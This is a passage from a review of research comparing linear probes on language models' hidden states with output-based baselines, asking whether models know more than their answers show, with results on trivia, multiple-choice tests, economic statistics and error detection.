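One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, for a total of eight pairs:

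| How to score an answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing it | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling it correct when asked | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external function for every model and every kind of question. It scored 40% higher on average, with an average lead of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

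The strongest external function was always the model's judgement of whether a given answer was correct. This is why Llama's gap was so small. The gap would have looked much larger if the researchers had used only the probability of the model writing each answer.

The probe was trained on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and training on half as many questions gave nearly the same results. The probe is unlikely to have learned the facts themselves, because the researchers removed overlapping questions, and knowing who wrote some books doesn't reveal who wrote another. The labels did teach it what the hidden states look like when an answer is correct, while the three external functions had no such training. The definition requires $T$ to beat *every* external function, including one that combines all three and learns from the same labels. The measured gap could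 therefore shrink with a better external function, although it could also grow with a better probe.

The gap also looks smaller when measured as a gain in accuracy. When the models chose the most likely word at each step, their answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe ranked highest raised it to 23.7%.

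A perfect choice among the samples would have been right 44.3% of the time, so the probe often failed to pick out a correct answer that was there. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer wherever it was missing, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked a correct answer that the model had never written in 1,000 attempts above every incorrect one. This is their best evidence that sampling alone can't recover everything in the hidden states. It would be stronger if they had also added equally unlikely incorrect answers, to check that the probe wasn't just favouring unusual ones.

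### Scoring the options in a multiple-choice test

Multiple-choice tests supply the incorrect answers, so a researcher doesn't need to sample them. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers across 50 labelled questions. They then scored each option on new questions by how far its hidden state pointed in the direction of this average.

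On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this was 9.7 to 32.0 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy from 48% to 80%. The researchers concluded that models internally distinguish correct from incorrect answers but rarely use this distinction when answering.

Here, a model's own answer was the option whose text it gave the highest length-adjusted probability after the question. This scoring can reject a correct option because its wording is unusual, and it never presents the options to the model together. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, this kind of score was always a weaker baseline than asking the model whether an answer was correct.

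A stronger baseline would be to ask the models that question about each option, or to list the options with letters so the models could compare them before answering. With either method, their answers might reveal some of the knowledge that seemed hidden.

The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A direction derived from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.7% to 80.4%. On three smaller models, a direction from TruthfulQA added 38 to 45 points, but one from science questions added only 5 to 13. The TruthfulQA labels may have added information to the direction about what misconceptions tend to sound like. This seems plausible because Cheang and colleagues found that well-learned errors and correct answers have similar hidden states.

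*Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that probes for correct answers carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. Armstrong and colleagues also tried their science direction on answers that a model wrote itself. They used it to choose among five attempts at each trivia question, and the chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, slightly less than the 36.0% for the model's most likely answer. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have scored 46.7%.

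### What fifty labels can teach a probe

Economic statistics make it easier for a probe to learn the property itself. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared the number each model wrote with the estimate from a linear probe trained on that model's hidden states. The data covered American companies and regions of the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union.

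The linear model's estimates usually ranked the regions or companies more accurately than the language models' written answers did. The written answers were as good or better for familiar figures such as population, but the linear model did much better on less common ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. With Llama 3 8B, the linear model needed only 50 labelled examples to beat the written answers on nearly every variable.

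But 50 labels may be enough to learn how a statistic relates to other information in the hidden states. If the hidden states record roughly where a county is and how rich it is, a linear model can learn that poorer counties have more overdue mortgages, even if the language model never estimated any county's overdue mortgages. To make copying harder, the researchers trained and tested on counties in different states, but a national pattern would still carry over.

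Two of their other results fit this explanation. For American companies, the linear model did as well on most variables when the prompt contained only the company's name as when it also named the statistic. And when the researchers trained the linear model on all but one variable and tested it on the one left out, its estimates were usually worse than the written answers. They should have been better if the hidden states stored an estimate of whichever statistic the prompt named, in a consistent form.

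Buckmann and colleagues did improve on the written answers without any true values for the new variable. They trained a small network on the model's written answers for that variable and true values for the others. Its estimates beat the written answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points of correlation. The only information about the new variable came from the model. But the network learned from answers about many places, which may have averaged out some of their errors, while the baseline used one answer per place.

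Longer reasoning recovered some of the information. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model it was based on. It did much better on the three county statistics where the ordinary model did worst, but not consistently better on the others. A linear model trained on the ordinary model's hidden states still beat both on most variables.

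Buckmann and colleagues also describe an earlier study of cities and regions with a fairer baseline, in which both predictors are trained on labels. Researchers asked a language model which other facts would help to predict a statistic, asked it for the values of those facts, and trained a predictor on its replies. That predictor did about as well as a linear model on the hidden states, so the apparent hidden knowledge mostly disappears in this comparison.

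### Training a predictor on the answers too

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong baseline of this kind, which predicts a model's mistakes from five sources: the answer, its format, its text, its probabilities together with repeated samples, and the prompt. They used the same labels to train one predictor on these sources and another on these sources plus the hidden states.

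They used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, a model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer counted as an error if it included a number that didn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test. The AUCs for detecting errors were:

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
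| Llama-3.1-8B, catalogue numbers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states alone reached an AUC of 0.94, which would look impressive if reported without a baseline. On the same task, the baseline scored 0.045 higher, and adding the hidden states improved it by less than 0.002. The conditional comparison shows this small gain, which subtracting one AUC from the other would hide.

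The catalogue numbers were easy to predict because the same number could appear in both training and test data. A predictor could learn which invented numbers a model tends to produce, and for Qwen the number alone gave an AUC of 0.983. This left little room for the hidden states to improve the predictions. The gains are more alike when measured as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, at about 14% on the catalogue numbers and 16% to 24% on the multiple-choice test.

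Improving the baseline reduced the largest gain from hidden states, which was Llama's. Llama often explained its choice, but the first baseline included only the text of the option it chose. Adding the full response raised the baseline's AUC from 0.7465 to 0.7689 and reduced the hidden states' gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen usually replied with just a letter, so its gain barely changed. Removing the probabilities and repeated samples from the baseline made the hidden states seem to add more, but only because the baseline had become worse.

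Even with the full response added, the gain was 0.0387, well above zero (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052). Both sides had the same labels, so a trained probe's usual advantage over an untrained answer can't explain the gain. But the multiple-choice baseline didn't include asking the model whether its chosen answer was correct, and that was the strongest external function in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Asking that question might reveal some of the remaining information.
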